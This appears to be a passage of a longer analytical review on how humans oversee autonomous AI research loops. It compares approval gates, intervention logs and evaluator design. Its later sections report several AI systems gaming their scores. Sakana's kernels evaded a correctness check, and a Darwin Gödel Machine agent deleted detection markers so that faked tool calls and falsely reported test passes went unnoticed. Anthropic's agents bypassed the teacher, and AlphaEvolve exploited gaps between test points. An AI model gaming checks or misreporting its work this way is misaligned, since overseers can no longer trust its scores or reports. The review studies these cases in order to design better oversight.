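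The team's follow-up did not repeat the comparison. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on Agent Laboratory, used only its autonomous mode.

### The gap between human and automated reviewers

Automated reviewers gave the 15 autonomous papers an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while the PhD students gave them 3.8. The automated score puts the average paper slightly above an accepted NeurIPS paper, and the human score puts it about two points below. The two groups also ranked the models in opposite orders. The models' scores are close enough that this reversal could be chance, but the 2.3-point gap between automated and human scores is hard to dismiss as chance.

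In an earlier test on 500 ordinary papers submitted to another conference, the automated reviewer was 65 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for human reviewers. It was evidently less accurate on papers written by agents.

This also affects how Agent Laboratory writes papers, because its writing module uses the same kind of reviewer as its scoring function, and the agent is prompted to maximise the score. The developers' reports scored higher than papers from The AI Scientist, an earlier autonomous system, but the developers found their own reports less satisfying to read. The score looks like a poor proxy for a good paper, and a loop that revises its drafts to raise such a score may mostly be tailoring them to the reviewer. People exposed the problem by rating finished papers, and there is no record that the co-pilots' checkpoints helped.

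### PaperClaw: revising a draft

PaperClaw starts from a field of study, proposes an idea, splits it into hypotheses and tests them one by one. It writes a paper when it judges the evidence sufficient. Before any experiment, it writes what Ye and colleagues call a main-result contract, which names the dataset, the baselines, the primary metric and the target outcome. An automatic check compares each planned experiment with the available hardware and blocks any that could not run.

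Each question the system shows the user comes with a recommended answer, which the user can accept, adjust or override. This makes guidance quick, but it may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because agreeing takes less effort than working out an alternative.

The system saves the output of each stage in its own file, so a revision doesn't require restarting the project. If the user asks for a clearer introduction, the system only has to redraft text, whereas a new primary metric would require new experiments. A user can therefore wait to comment until the draft is complete and all the results are available. But by then, any experiments run under a bad metric have already used their budget.

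Ye and colleagues compared one autonomous paper with one guided paper, on different topics. An AI judge, a Claude model, scored both.

| Criterion (1 to 10) | Autonomous | Guided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Soundness | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Experimental rigour | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Clarity | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Overall | 6.5 in the table, 7.0 in the text | 7.0 |

Ye and colleagues write that the guided and autonomous papers tied at 7.0 overall, but their table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The two papers have the same scores for soundness and rigour, and the guided one is clearer.

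A separate autonomous draft stopped at the feasibility check without measuring anything and scored only 3.0. Ye and colleagues infer from the contrast that human steering mainly improves the weakest runs. But they do not report a guided version of this draft, so it is plausible but untested that a person would have saved it.

### Why one pair of papers cannot isolate guidance

A paper's score depends on its topic, luck in that run, the judge's errors and the effect of guidance. Comparing one guided paper with one unguided paper gives only a single difference in scores, which cannot separate these four influences. For example, the two papers would tie if guidance added one point but the guided paper's topic was one point harder, or if guidance lowered the score by one point but the topic was one point easier.

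Chance alone could produce a half-point gap. The AutoResearchClaw results implied a standard deviation of roughly 1.9 points between repeated runs on one topic. If PaperClaw's runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, more than five times the gap in the table. This is only a rough estimate, because the systems and scales differ.

Using one judge for both papers helps if it overrates them equally, because the difference between their scores is then unchanged. It doesn't help if the overrating depends on the topic or the quality of the prose, and the guided paper gained most in clarity. Ye and colleagues removed names and other identifying details from the papers, instructed the judge not to reward polish, and set it to give repeatable scores. But repeatable scores can still be wrong, and Agent Laboratory's automated reviewers differed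 from human readers by 2.3 points.

PaperClaw's saved files would make a much better experiment fairly easy. A team could let the system finish a draft, copy the project, and have a person guide one copy while the other continues alone with the same amount of computing. Repeating this on a dozen topics, and having people compare the results without knowing which copy was guided, would measure what the person added.

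### A higher average or fewer failures

Agent Laboratory's results suggest that feedback raises average quality, while PaperClaw's suggest that it rescues runs that would have failed. Rescued runs alone could also explain Agent Laboratory's higher average. If guidance did nothing for successful runs but raised stalled ones from 3 to 7, and one run in seven stalled, the average would rise by 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57, almost exactly Agent Laboratory's gain. The scores of individual papers would show whether guidance raised all of them or only the lowest.

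In AutoResearchClaw, targeted advice raised acceptances without raising the number of valid papers, which gives some reason to think that guidance does more than help runs finish. But a run can finish without measuring anything useful, as the eight identical zeros on topic T10 showed, so "rescue" has to include those papers too.

Where to put an approval gate depends on which explanation is right. If feedback improves most runs, each run should stop for a person at the stages where feedback helps most, despite the extra time this takes. If feedback mainly rescues failing runs, software can check for warning signs, such as a blocked experiment or an empty results file, and alert someone only when one appears.

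In a hypothetical example, 3 of 20 runs stall, and guiding a run takes two hours. Guiding every run takes 40 hours, and guiding only the stalled ones takes 6. The other 34 hours are wasted if guidance helps only stalled runs, but if it also improves the 17 healthy runs, guiding only the stalled ones gives up that improvement.

Agents may not always need a person to rescue them. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on retrieving telecom support tickets, found that research agents often had operational problems that required human "babysitting". The researchers handled some of these problems by adding software around the agents, and they acknowledge that newer agents may need less help. I expect human gates to become less useful for this kind of failure as systems improve.

 

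### Objective errors in the two studies

Neither study recorded an objective error that a person caught or missed at a gate. *Agent Laboratory* lists failures that a reviewer might have caught. In some runs every method scored 0 per cent accuracy, and the agents ran out of steps before correcting it. One GPT-4o paper about image models described experimental settings that the system had never used, including a number of "reasoning steps" that varied with the complexity of a query. The developers do not connect these failures to the co-pilot runs, so the failures don't show how often a reviewer would have noticed them.

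An approval gate triggered only when a run stalls would miss most errors in the objective, because a loop with the wrong objective usually keeps running. If PaperClaw's contract specified a poor primary metric, the system could still collect measurements, reach verdicts and compile a tidy paper. The contract usefully prevents the system from loosening its target after seeing the results, but it also keeps a badly chosen metric in place until a user changes it.

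Questioning the metric before the experiments start wastes the least time and money. In Agent Laboratory's autonomous runs with o1-mini, planning took about 52 seconds and cost $0.22, while the experiments took 35 minutes of an hour-long run. Redoing a poor plan therefore takes about a minute, plus the reviewer's time. At that stage, a person can spot a missing objective or a doubtful proxy, but not a fault in the scoring code, because the agents haven't written it yet.

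## Long research runs in which every human intervention was recorded

Unlike the studies of Agent Laboratory and PaperClaw, which compare finished papers, the logs of two longer runs list what the people guiding the work did. In one run, an agent designed neural networks for about ten weeks, and the researchers recorded nine interventions. In the other, a system called MatHarness worked on a question about catalysts for several weeks, with sixteen interventions.

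In both runs, people mostly set the direction, repaired the infrastructure or approved something the system had proposed. In MatHarness, more exact calculations and an auditing agent exposed the clearest objective errors, and a person then approved the follow-up work. Each log covers a single run, and nobody repeated the work without the interventions, so the logs don't show what would have happened without them.

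### Ten weeks of neural network design

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that acted as the only researcher on one design problem. Most vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network, divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. The agent had to design a network that relates channels instead, where a channel is a map of how strongly one learned feature appears across the picture. Published recipes mostly assume patches, so the agent could not simply copy one.

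The research brief set out the question, the design constraints, the budget and the measure of success, which was accuracy on a fixed set of held-out images. A second document fixed the workflow, in which nobody approved individual experiments. For each experiment, the agent read its log, proposed a single change, wrote down its reasons, submitted one training job and ended its turn. When the job finished, the agent compared the result with that of the best design so far, the "champion". If the new design did better, it became the champion. Otherwise, the agent reverted the change.

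The agent ran about 100 experiments and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent, and the first experiment accounted for 21.41 of those 26.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy rose from 81.34 to 83.37 per cent. Eighteen experiments on the much larger ImageNet added only 0.26 points.

| When | What people did | Purpose |
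| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of phase 1 (CIFAR-10) | Issued the brief and the workflow | Starting brief |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, and not to keep checking the queue | Infrastructure |
| Start of phase 1b (CIFAR-10) | Gave access to papers and code repositories, permitted code changes, and required a source for each idea or a statement that it had none | Direction |
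| Start of phase 2 (CIFAR-100) | Enlarged the network, changed the dataset and told the agent to re-tune its training settings | Scientific correction |
| During phase 2 | Flagged a plateau and told the agent to put structural changes before changes to settings | Direction |
| During phase 2 | Made the agent read its full log each session and introduced a summary document | Infrastructure |
| End of phase 2 | Required bold structural ideas and a novelty check, with five example directions | Direction |
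| Start of phase 3 (ImageNet) | Switched the benchmark | Direction |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project | Stopping |

Safdar and Saadeldin call this record of nine interventions complete, but their appendix mentions other repairs. For example, they wrote a script to block training on a shared login computer after the agent had tried it twice. The record also does not show the one or two hours a day they spent watching for failures during active phases, which would total 70 to 140 hours if all ten weeks counted as active.

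### Redirecting the agent at a plateau

The instruction to prefer structural changes has no exact date, but the order of the experiments suggests it came between experiments 15 and 16 of phase 2. Experiments 11 to 15 changed only settings, and experiments 16 to 27 all changed code. If so, the agent followed the instruction at once. Before the switch to code changes, 8 of 14 experiments beat the champion, adding 1.84 points in total. After it, only 2 of 17 did, adding 0.19 points. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because further tuning of the settings might have yielded even less.

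The instruction to re-tune the training settings looks more productive. Two techniques that had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 raised it on CIFAR-100, and together they accounted for 1.07 of the 2.03 points gained in phase 2. Safdar and Saadeldin write that the agent re-tested its old settings only because people told it to, but in a table in the same paper they attribute the re-testing to the agent's own tendencies.

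Late in phase 3, the agent described a plateau and repeatedly called for a different family of designs in its notes, but each time it proposed another variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin blame the workflow for much of this caution. It kept a change only if it beat the champion, a form of hill-climbing that leaves no room to return to an earlier design or combine two changes that had failed separately. On this account, the people who flagged the plateau were partly correcting for a human-written rule.

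General encouragement had mixed results in another run. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) records 22 human inputs during the 25.5 hours an agent spent improving a tool that predicts other models' decisions. Fifteen concerned set-up and process, such as restarting the loop, and three concerned research direction. After 21 experiments without progress, the researchers told the agent to "try more radical approaches", and it devised the first version to beat the strongest existing method. Almost seven hours later they gave similar encouragement, and the agent spent 4.5 hours on ideas that all made the results worse.

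The keep-or-revert rule in the neural network study accepted gains too small to distinguish from luck, and none of the nine interventions addressed this. Three of the ten changes accepted in phase 2 raised accuracy by 0.01 points. If the held-out set was the standard one of 10,000 images, that is a single image, and retraining the same network would normally change the score by more. The agent in *Pando* recognised a similar problem without help and switched to a larger test after the same code scored 83.5 per cent in one run and 77.3 in another.

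Safdar and Saadeldin's list of experiments also includes a discarded phase 2 design that scored 84.11 per cent, higher than the eventual champion's 83.37. The list doesn't include a reason for discarding it, so a reviewer would have had good grounds to ask for one. The design may have trained for longer or exceeded the budget.

### MatHarness: sixteen interventions

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied copper–zinc alloys, which are used to make methanol. The system had to work out whether zinc atoms tend to sit at the surface of the metal or in the interior, and how molecules attached to the surface change that tendency. It calculated the energies involved using density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical method, and a machine-learned model, which is much faster but less reliable.

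A Researcher agent ran the calculations, and a separate Auditor agent looked for inconsistencies and unsupported claims. People could send instructions or decide on the system's proposals, and the software logged each intervention. The work took about 970 GPU-hours, mostly for 50 main DFT calculations and their related tests and restarts.

Fei and colleagues define seven categories of intervention: initial specification, domain clarification, local correction, goal steering, method constraint, auditor escalation and termination. The run had one initial specification, three local corrections, one method constraint and two cases of goal steering. The other nine interventions were approvals at decision forks, which Fei and colleagues group with auditor escalations.

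The paper treats both the local corrections and the method constraint as one-time technical fixes that the system can store and reuse. The three local corrections were indeed infrastructure repairs. People matched DFT jobs to suitable hardware, stopped the agents from killing processes on shared machines, and fixed a calculation that kept restarting from a damaged file.

The method constraint was a scientific decision to discard any result in which the attached molecules shift the energy by more than 0.5 electronvolts (eV), because a shift that large suggests that the surface has rearranged. The rule removed 8 of 25 data points, and future projects will inherit it. Filtering results by size can also remove real effects. Fei and colleagues' final account of one molecule, formate, nevertheless includes a shift of −0.65 eV, above the limit. People can introduce objective errors as well as catch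 them, and a stored rule can carry such an error into later work.

### The nine approvals

| Fork | What the person approved | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | A research proposal and its experiment plan | A debate among several agents |
| F2 | The same numerical sampling density for every surface | The Auditor found that a comparison had mixed densities |
| F3 | Spending the DFT budget in the order the fast model suggested | The fast model's scan of 171 configurations |
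| F4 | A check of the fast model against DFT | A proposal to validate the fast model |
| F5 | Using the fast model only to order the queue | DFT had contradicted its predictions |
| F6 | Keeping calculations that had levelled off without meeting the strict convergence test | 29 of the 50 main calculations ended this way |
| F7 | Extending the study from copper-rich to zinc-rich alloys | A proposal to widen the study |
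| F8 | Moving computing time to a new series of formate calculations | The Auditor found a confounded comparison |
| F9 | The final set of claims | The audit had led to one withdrawal and several weaker claims |

F4 and F5 concern the most serious objective error in the run, a poor proxy. The fast model predicted that most of the molecules would hardly affect where the zinc went, but in DFT, 14 of 17 usable data points showed the molecules pushing zinc away from the surface, 2 showed them drawing it there, and 1 showed no clear effect. This became the paper's main finding, so a study that had relied on the fast model would have reached the wrong conclusion.

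It is less clear how much the approval at F4 contributed. The person authorised the check, and the DFT results exposed the error. But the main DFT budget had already been committed at F3, and the calculations it covered might have revealed the error anyway. The size of the error is also uncertain, because Fei and colleagues elsewhere say that a fast model and DFT agreed on the direction of the effect in 13 of 15 cases.

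F5 reduced the fast model's influence, but the model's ranking still determined which configurations went to the front of the DFT queue. With 171 candidates and a limited budget, a misleading ranking could keep important cases from ever being calculated.

F8 dealt with an uninformative measurement. The draft paper's central claim was that formate draws zinc to the surface on one face of the copper crystal and pushes it away on another. The Auditor pointed out that formate coverage also differed between the two faces (0.19 and 0.08), so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the face. Extra calculations showed that formate draws zinc to the surface on both faces when coverage is low. The system withdrew its claim before publication.

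All nine entries in the log are approvals. The log would look the same whether the proposals were good or the reviewer approved everything. Fei and colleagues did not plant faulty proposals to test this, so the log cannot be used to estimate the gate-value model's d, the chance that review finds and fixes an error.

### Who noticed the problem

Sorting the entries by purpose shows how differently people spent their interventions in the two runs.

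| Purpose | Neural network study | MatHarness | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting brief | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 3 | Mostly people |
| Direction, scope and budget | 4 | 5 (F1, F3, F7 and two changes of goal) | People in the neural network study; agents made the proposals at the three MatHarness forks |
| Scientific checks, corrections and standards | 1 | 7 (F2, F4, F5, F6, F8, F9 and the 0.5 eV rule) | People for the re-tuning and the 0.5 eV rule; the Auditor for at least F2 and F8; DFT results for F5 |
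| Stopping | 1 | 0 | People |

Even when every intervention is logged, it can be unclear whether a human or the system deserves the credit. Fei and colleagues list the repair of the restarting calculation as a human correction, but in their main text they credit MatHarness with tracing the fault. They also describe a change in the research goal as human steering in one place and as the system's own response to evidence in another.

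*SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark built from research decisions that people had changed, has categories for substituting a proxy for the real target and for treating a measurement defect as evidence. These resemble the errors behind F4 and F8. No recorded intervention in the neural network study addressed either kind of error, although its 0.01-point improvements would have been a good candidate.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed record. One scientist worked with a team of agents that chose where to take X-ray measurements on a sample. Afterwards, an AI audit of the full transcripts traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. In three sessions, the scientist caught another participant's error in 18, 8 and 18 per cent of all corrections. These shares are approximate, since a human annotator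 confirmed only 62 to 86 per cent of the sampled chains of events.

The scientist caught a minority of the problems, but some of these concerned what the loop was pursuing. For instance, the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards one crystal structure when they should have favoured another. The agents then found and corrected a bias in the rule that selected the next measurement. In another case, the coordinating agent had confirmed a minimum step of 0.01 millimetres between measurements, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. An agent then fixed the code.

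These are the clearest cases in the logs of a person finding an objective error. The scientist had live plots and knew what the sample should look like, so could see the fault even though the settings seemed correct. But the study covers one scientist at one facility and cannot show how often such errors went unnoticed.

### An agent that decides when to ask

In all these runs, someone or something had to notice a problem before anyone could correct it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, give part of that job to an agent. Their system, Deep Research, searches the literature and analyses datasets in repeated cycles. After each cycle, a "continue research" agent decides whether to go on or ask the user. It has seven grounds for pausing:

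- The results contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis.
- The user's question is ambiguous, or the work may be moving away from what the user wanted.
- The possible next steps lead in incompatible directions.
- The hypothesis is stable and well supported, and more work would add little.
- The system has already answered the question sufficiently.
- The same evidence supports several competing conclusions.
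- The next step is a complex analysis that the user did not request.

By default, the system can run up to five cycles before pausing for human input. A fully autonomous mode removes the pauses and allows up to 20 cycles. The online documentation, BioAgents' *Deep Research*, also describes a "steering" mode that pauses for input after every cycle, as SAGA does in semi-pilot mode. According to the documentation, the deciding agent receives the completed tasks, the current hypothesis, the suggested next steps, the number of cycles and the mode, and returns a decision with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

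This rule shares a weakness with AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause. If the loop doesn't detect that its objective is wrong, nothing triggers a request for human input. In MatHarness, the fast model's predictions supported a plausible explanation until DFT calculations contradicted them. A rule that pauses on contradictions could have stopped the run after those calculations, but not earlier, when a person could have questioned the proxy with less effort.

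Two of the grounds for pausing, a stable hypothesis and a sufficiently answered question, can bring in a person even when nothing looks wrong. But that person is told that the work has succeeded, which encourages automation bias. A plateau like the one in the neural network study might also trigger a pause for low returns if the deciding agent acts on what it observes. The neural network agent failed to do that in phase 3.

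Weidener and colleagues argue for selective checkpoints because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, 100 steps have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The calculation is correct if errors are independent, and it is a reason to find errors early, but the seven grounds for pausing cover only errors that leave a visible sign. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the data-analysis agent, so nobody knows how often the pause rule stops at the right time.

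The five-cycle limit brings in the user even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem. But a loop that waits for a reply stalls if nobody answers. In trial runs for *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a replicated study of materials research, one agent lost 39.2 hours because nobody answered an account-limit message.

The same trials exposed more than a dozen false signs of success, including a simulation that exited normally after a fatal input error. The investigators responded with a rule to judge each step's success by its output. A pause rule could use the same test, with software inspecting the output files and calling a person if the files did not match the agent's report. That would catch some faulty measurements, though not a poor proxy, without relying on the agent to find its own errors.

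## Loops that improved a faulty score, and who noticed

Few of the interventions in those logs dealt with an objective error. Other evidence comes from developers' published accounts of loops that raised their scores without doing the intended task. Sakana AI's kernel-writing system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve all produced such cases in 2025 and 2026.

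An outsider exposed the fault in Sakana's system about a day after release by testing the code. The other developers reported the faults in their own systems. Most of the faults were in scoring code, baselines or logs, so a person who approved only a description of the objective would not have seen them.

### Sakana AI: code that avoided its own test

A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on an Nvidia graphics processor, for instance to multiply two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, as kernels and then tries to speed them up. Language models propose variants, software compares each variant's output with PyTorch's, and the fastest variants that match guide the next round. The tasks came from KernelBench,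 a public set of 250 operations.

The system tried to write kernels that do the same computation as PyTorch in less time. A kernel's score was PyTorch's running time divided by its own, and only kernels that passed the correctness check counted. On the original project page, Lange and colleagues reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median speedup was 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch.

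The report is dated 20 February 2025. By the next day, users of X had tried the system's output, and one reported a threefold slowdown (TechCrunch, reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*). Another user examined the kernels and found that some exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Sakana confirmed this and added that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

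Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave a preliminary correction, saying the real gain would be closer to 10 to 100 per cent, or 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report.

In the revised report, Lange and colleagues at Sakana write that they also checked their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for exploitative or trivial code. They do not say whether they did this before the release, but if they did, the check missed the memory exploit.

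The revised report also still lists a speedup of at least 50 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Here the kernel was correct and did run 51 times faster than the PyTorch baseline, but most of the gain came from the baseline's inefficiency. Multiplying an n-by-n diagonal matrix by an n-by-m matrix only requires scaling each row, which takes nm multiplications. The baseline treated the diagonal matrix as an ordinary one, which takes n²m. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) listed the operation among KernelBench's compromised tasks for this reason.

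In another compromised task, the correct output was the same for every input. A kernel that relied on that constant output recorded a speedup of about 124 times.

The September team ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the compromised tasks. Their tables list 88 tasks as compromised. Roughly 60 of those failed only the test for an inefficient baseline, which an AI model applied, so the corrected figure also depends on an AI's judgement.

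METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks and published a filtered version of the benchmark on 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana's report. Lange and colleagues cite this work but kept the original tasks to compare their results directly with KernelBench's.

Sakana first closed the loopholes in its evaluation code and then built a new benchmark that varies the starting values, tests several input configurations and measures running time in more than one way. The benchmark showed that some kernels tuned on one input size lost their advantage on others. The team also added AI reviewers that screen each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors, with accuracies between 73 and 82 per cent. None of these three reviews would catch a slow baseline, because they look only for errors in the kernel itself.

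### The Darwin Gödel Machine: a perfect score after two changes

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers, and that agent produces a modified version of itself. Software then tests the new version. Nobody approves the changes, but people can inspect the record of them in the archive.

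The faulty score arose in a side experiment that aimed to stop the language model inside the agent from hallucinating tool use. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running any tool. In one example, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had not run them.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without imitation. Once it had achieved that, it could earn up to one more if the model used tools in all its calls. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

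The run lasted 150 iterations. One agent, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the detector looked for, although agents had been told not to change them, and the hallucinations continued undetected. The second-best agent, node 96, scored 1.67 by actually reducing the hallucinations. If the points are all-or-nothing, the gap between the two scores is one point on one task.

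A loop that favours high scorers would tend to build new versions from node 114. Zhang and colleagues noticed that its score was false and published the code change that caused it. They do not say what led them to check or how long it took.

The agent could not read the detection functions at any point in this run. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could read those functions. But the markers came from code that the agent could edit, so hiding the functions did not protect the data they relied on. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest a component that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system and that the agent cannot modify.

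### Anthropic: methods that skipped the teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a loop that investigated how much a strong model can learn from a weaker model's flawed teaching. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

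Here w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the best the strong model could achieve, and s is what it achieves after learning from the teacher. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model could reach 80 per cent but reaches 75, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a remote server scored each idea by performance gap recovered (PGR). They reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat tasks in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days.

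The agents gamed the score in some of their other entries. On maths tasks, one agent skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. In the invented example above, if the most common answer were right 78 per cent of the time, this would give a PGR of 0.9 without any teaching. On a coding task where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the answer.

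The score did not require the improvement to come from the teacher. This fault was closer to a missing objective than to a miscalculation, and keeping the scoring code on a separate server could not fix it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the server calculated these scores wrongly.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The announcement does not give their scores or specify whether a person or a program found them, from what material, or how quickly.

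The 0.97 score on the chat tasks was genuine, but it was a limited guide to how well the method would work elsewhere. On new datasets, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple measure, so it does not rule out the method working at that scale.

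In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This time, the researchers also checked whether the models kept their general abilities. The improvement from the best method for reducing deception held in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. Tests like these make it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

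### AlphaEvolve: a rule checked only at some points

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A person writes an evaluator that scores a mathematical object, and AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for objects with higher scores. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems and matched the best known solutions to 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

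Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Others tested a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

An invented example shows how the second fault works. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

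A more cautious evaluator can allow for the gaps between points. If the function's slope never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest point, so the evaluator should require a value of at least Lh/2 at every point. Here L is 20π and h is 0.1, so the required value is about 3.14 and the function fails. The mathematicians found that AlphaEvolve could choose its own spacing, provided the score was conservative about such errors.

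The mathematicians could also check a finished construction without relying on the score. In one case, an AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and another, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. AlphaProof could not handle the proof for a harder version of the problem, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Few of the loops in other fields have a test this decisive.

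### How the faults came to light

Outsiders could test Sakana's claims because the company had released its kernels. If it had published only a table of speedups, they could have doubted the numbers, but finding the cause would have been much harder.

Sakana's choice of which numbers to publish also mattered, because readers are more likely to question a speedup of 381 times than a median of 1.52. The revised report has the same medians as the original project page. This may mean that the exploit affected few tasks, since a few false values barely move a median, or that nobody recalculated them. Either way, a reviewer who saw only the median in an analyser summary would have had little reason to look further.

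Node 114's score was similarly odd because it was perfect after two changes. The eight identical zeros in AutoResearchClaw's T10 run were another warning sign. A reviewer has no reason to question an ordinary-looking improvement unless a second measure conflicts with it.

That kind of disagreement exposed a fault at Poolside, which develops coding models. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* recounts that a model's score on a software benchmark jumped 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen as much, so staff suspected a fault, and they found the main exploit easily. This happened in a training run, not a research loop, but a loop could make the same comparison after every cycle.

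### Which kind of review would have worked

Nobody reran these loops with a reviewer in place, so every answer in this table is an inference from how the fault worked.

| Fault | Approving each change | Reading an analyser summary | Checking the scoring function before the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakana: kernels avoided the correctness check | Possibly, if an expert read the code closely | Only by raising doubts about an extreme speedup | Possibly, if someone tried to break the check |
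| Sakana: slow baselines | Unlikely, because the kernels were correct | Unlikely | Yes, by inspecting the baselines |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: missing markers | Yes, if the reviewer knew what the markers were for | Probably not | Probably, by asking what the agent could edit |
| Anthropic: methods that skipped the teacher | Probably, because the method made no use of the teacher | Perhaps, if it described the method accurately | Probably, by testing a method with no teacher |
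| AlphaEvolve: gaps between test points | Unlikely without further calculation | Unlikely | Yes, by testing a function that breaks the rule |

Approving each change seems most useful when the problem is visible in the change and there are few enough changes to read. The code that produced node 114 replaced text markers with a "structured format", according to a comment in the code. A hurried reviewer might have mistaken this for tidying, but one who remembered the instruction about markers would have had a clear reason to reject it.

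Having a person approve every kernel would have been impractical for Sakana. Its system produced 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 passed the correctness check. At five minutes each, reading the ones that passed would take about 1,460 hours. Reading only the best kernel for each of the 186 successful tasks would take 15.5 hours, which a team could manage before publication. But five minutes may not be enough to find a subtle memory exploit, and Sakana's own check of its top kernels adds to that doubt.

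Summaries do worst in the table because an agent that writes the summary can repeat the false score or describe a harmful change as an improvement. The hallucinated test results in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are an extreme example, since anyone who read only the model's prose would have concluded that the software worked.

SAGA's co-pilot mode would have helped less than its name suggests, because the person approves the objectives but not the scoring code. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject sensible objectives like "make this kernel faster" and "stop hallucinated tool calls." Anthropic's case is the only one where carefully discussing the objective's wording might have been enough, by prompting someone to add that the model must learn from its teacher.

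### Testing the score before the run

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a March 2026 study that also used AlphaEvolve, gives part of this job to the mathematician, who must design evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". A reviewer can check this by reading the evaluator's code or by running the evaluator on examples whose correct score is already known.

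Sakana could test its system by submitting deliberately wrong kernels and confirming that they fail. Zhang and colleagues could have tried their detector on an agent that hallucinated but wrote no markers. The agent would have received a high score, which would have exposed the problem. Anthropic could measure how much of the gap a method recovers without a teacher. The AlphaEvolve team could submit a function that breaks the rule between test points.

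These tests take little time compared with the work they protect. Setting up a problem in AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, and a main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks. In the gate-value model, the loss prevented (L) is large, and the team spends the review effort (c) only once unless the loop can change its own scoring functions, as SAGA can.

This approach depends on the reviewer thinking of the exploit. A search that tries thousands of programs may find an exploit that nobody imagined, and a test with a few ordinary wrong answers could easily miss a memory exploit. It therefore makes sense to examine the scoring function again when the first unusually high scores arrive, because there are then actual programs to inspect. Anthropic recommends both using evaluations that the agents cannot tamper with and having humans inspect the agents' results and methods.

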